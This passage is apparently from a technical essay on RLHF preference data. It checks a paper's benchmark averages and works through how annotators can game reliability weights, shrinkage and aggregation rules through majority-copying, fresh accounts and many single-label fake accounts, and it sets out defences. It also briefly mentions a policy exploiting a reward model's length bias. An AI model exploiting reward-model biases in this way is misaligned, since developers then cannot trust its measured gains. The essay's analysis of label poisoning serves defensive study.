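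Duan and colleagues also trained two language models with PPO and measured their accuracy on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points over the starting models, but the starting averages in their table don't match the individual results beside them. Averaging those individual results gives the following figures.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary reward model | Non-negative reward model |
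|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1% | 62.8% | 62.3% |

The gains are therefore about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the 7.5-point gain comes from two benchmarks, on trivia and reading comprehension, and the average gain on the other six is 0.6 points. The second model lost 12 points on a test of common sense. Benchmark accuracy is also an indirect measure of overoptimisation, since a policy can exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers without becoming less accurate on trivia questions. The best-of-n tests are better evidence for the method because they compare the reward with a separate standard as n increases.

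### What reliability weights encourage

Annotators also respond to how developers use their labels. Some depend on a reliability score for their pay or future work, and a few may want to push a model toward their own views.

A reliability model without known answers counts dissent as error, which gives annotators a reason to hide their dissent. Suppose an annotator's honest judgments match the majority on 6 of 20 pairs. With the Beta(8,2) prior from earlier, their estimated accuracy is (8 + 6)/(10 + 20), or 0.47, and their labels have almost no weight. If they instead guess the majority's answer and are right every time, their estimated accuracy is 0.93 and each label has a weight of 2.64. These guesses look better to the developer but add no information about what the annotator prefers. An annotator can also gain weight by agreeing with the majority on uncontroversial pairs, then use that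 weight on the few pairs they care about.

Shrinkage for low counts weakens both the reward and the punishment, but it gives a new account the weight of a typical annotator. An annotator whose score has fallen below average can therefore regain an average weight by opening a new account, if the developer doesn't check identities.

When a task has right answers, including questions with known answers makes it harder for raters to gain weight by copying the majority, but it uses up labels. Repeating questions doesn't catch strategic raters, because they can answer consistently.

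### One prolific account or many thin ones

In recommender-system research, a shilling attack is the use of fake profiles to promote or demote an item. The shrinkage that protects honest newcomers also makes many small fake accounts harder to handle than one large one. Suppose 50 labels all go against a majority too large for them to change.

| | One account with 50 labels | 50 accounts with one label each |
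|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Weight of each label | −1.87 | +0.98 |

The evidence about the single account is enough for the model to discount its labels, and even to count them as evidence for the opposite answer. Each of the 50 small accounts provides almost no evidence of its reliability, so the model rates it as slightly less reliable than a typical account. If the small accounts instead concentrate on pairs with few other labels, they can become the majority on those pairs, and the model will then rate honest annotators as unreliable.

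A similar asymmetry arises when a hierarchical model estimates the population mean, because it weights each account in proportion to $1/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n)$, where $n$ is the account's number of ratings. With the variances of the PRISM offsets, an account with 50 ratings has 5.3 times the influence of an account with one, and no number of ratings can raise this ratio above 5.8. Fifty accounts with one rating each together have 50 times the influence of one such account. Complete pooling would give both sets of 50 ratings equal influence. The hierarchical model therefore limits a prolific rater's influence well, but it assumes that each account belongs to a different person.

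Items with few ratings are the easiest to manipulate. Suppose a recommender shrinks item offsets with a penalty equivalent to five extra ratings. If an item has $n$ honest ratings that are average and $k$ fake ratings that are each 1.4 stars higher, the fake ratings raise its offset by $1.4k/(n + k + 5)$.

| Honest ratings | Fake ratings | Rise without shrinkage | Rise with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
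| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| 5,600 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Shrinkage protects well against one fake rating but much less against five. The last row has as many honest ratings as the average film in the Netflix data, whereas model responses have very few. Because a reward model pools similar responses, a few false labels on an unusual topic could affect all its predictions about that topic.

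Developers can reduce the risk of exploitation by assigning pairs at random, so that annotators can't choose where to concentrate their labels. However, the data then no longer reflect what people would ask about.

A developer can also require a minimum number of ratings per account. With the PRISM variances, requiring ten ratings cuts the influence of each fake rating on the population mean by about 60%, because the same number of fake ratings now comes from a tenth as many accounts. But the rule also discards the ratings of honest people who stop after five, which hierarchical estimation is meant to use. A developer can instead add a level to the model for accounts that joined through the same channel, which limits the group's combined influence much as the model already limits that of one prolific account. This would also limit the influence of an honest community whose members joined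 through the same channel and agree with each other.

### Making honesty the best strategy

Another approach is to choose a learning method under which lying doesn't help. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a method strategyproof if no labeller can get a policy they like better by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. A weaker version lets a labeller gain at most a small fixed amount by lying. The definition covers labellers who answer according to a false set of preferences, but not those who flip individual labels after seeing which pairs they got.

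Averages fail this test. Suppose three people want responses of 100, 100 and 400 words, and the developer trains for the average of what they report. If everyone is honest, the target is 200 words. If the third person claims to want 1,000, the target becomes 400, which is what that person wants. With the median, the target is 100 words whatever the third person claims, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating.

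The median has drawbacks even when everyone is honest. If a person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, total dissatisfaction in this example is 50% higher at the median of 100 words than at the average of 200. Unlike the average, the median also ignores how strongly a minority feels. When preferences are normally distributed, the median requires about 57% more people than the average to reach the same precision.

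Choices between two responses already limit exaggeration to some extent. Someone with a reward gap of 1 in favour of B would honestly choose B 73% of the time, and can at most exaggerate by choosing it every time. If the other nine annotators in a group of ten have a gap of 1 in favour of A, that exaggeration lowers the pooled gap in favour of A from 0.78 to 0.65. On a 100-point slider, a person can exaggerate a slight preference into a difference of 99 points.

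Strategyproofness concerns one labeller at a time, with everyone else's reports held fixed, so it doesn't cover someone who controls many accounts. If 100 honest people have normally distributed preferences and one person uses 50 additional accounts to report extreme preferences in the same direction, the median moves by 0.67 standard deviations. Checking that each account belongs to a different person deals with this more directly than any estimator can, but it costs money and may deter people who would share an unpopular view only anonymously.
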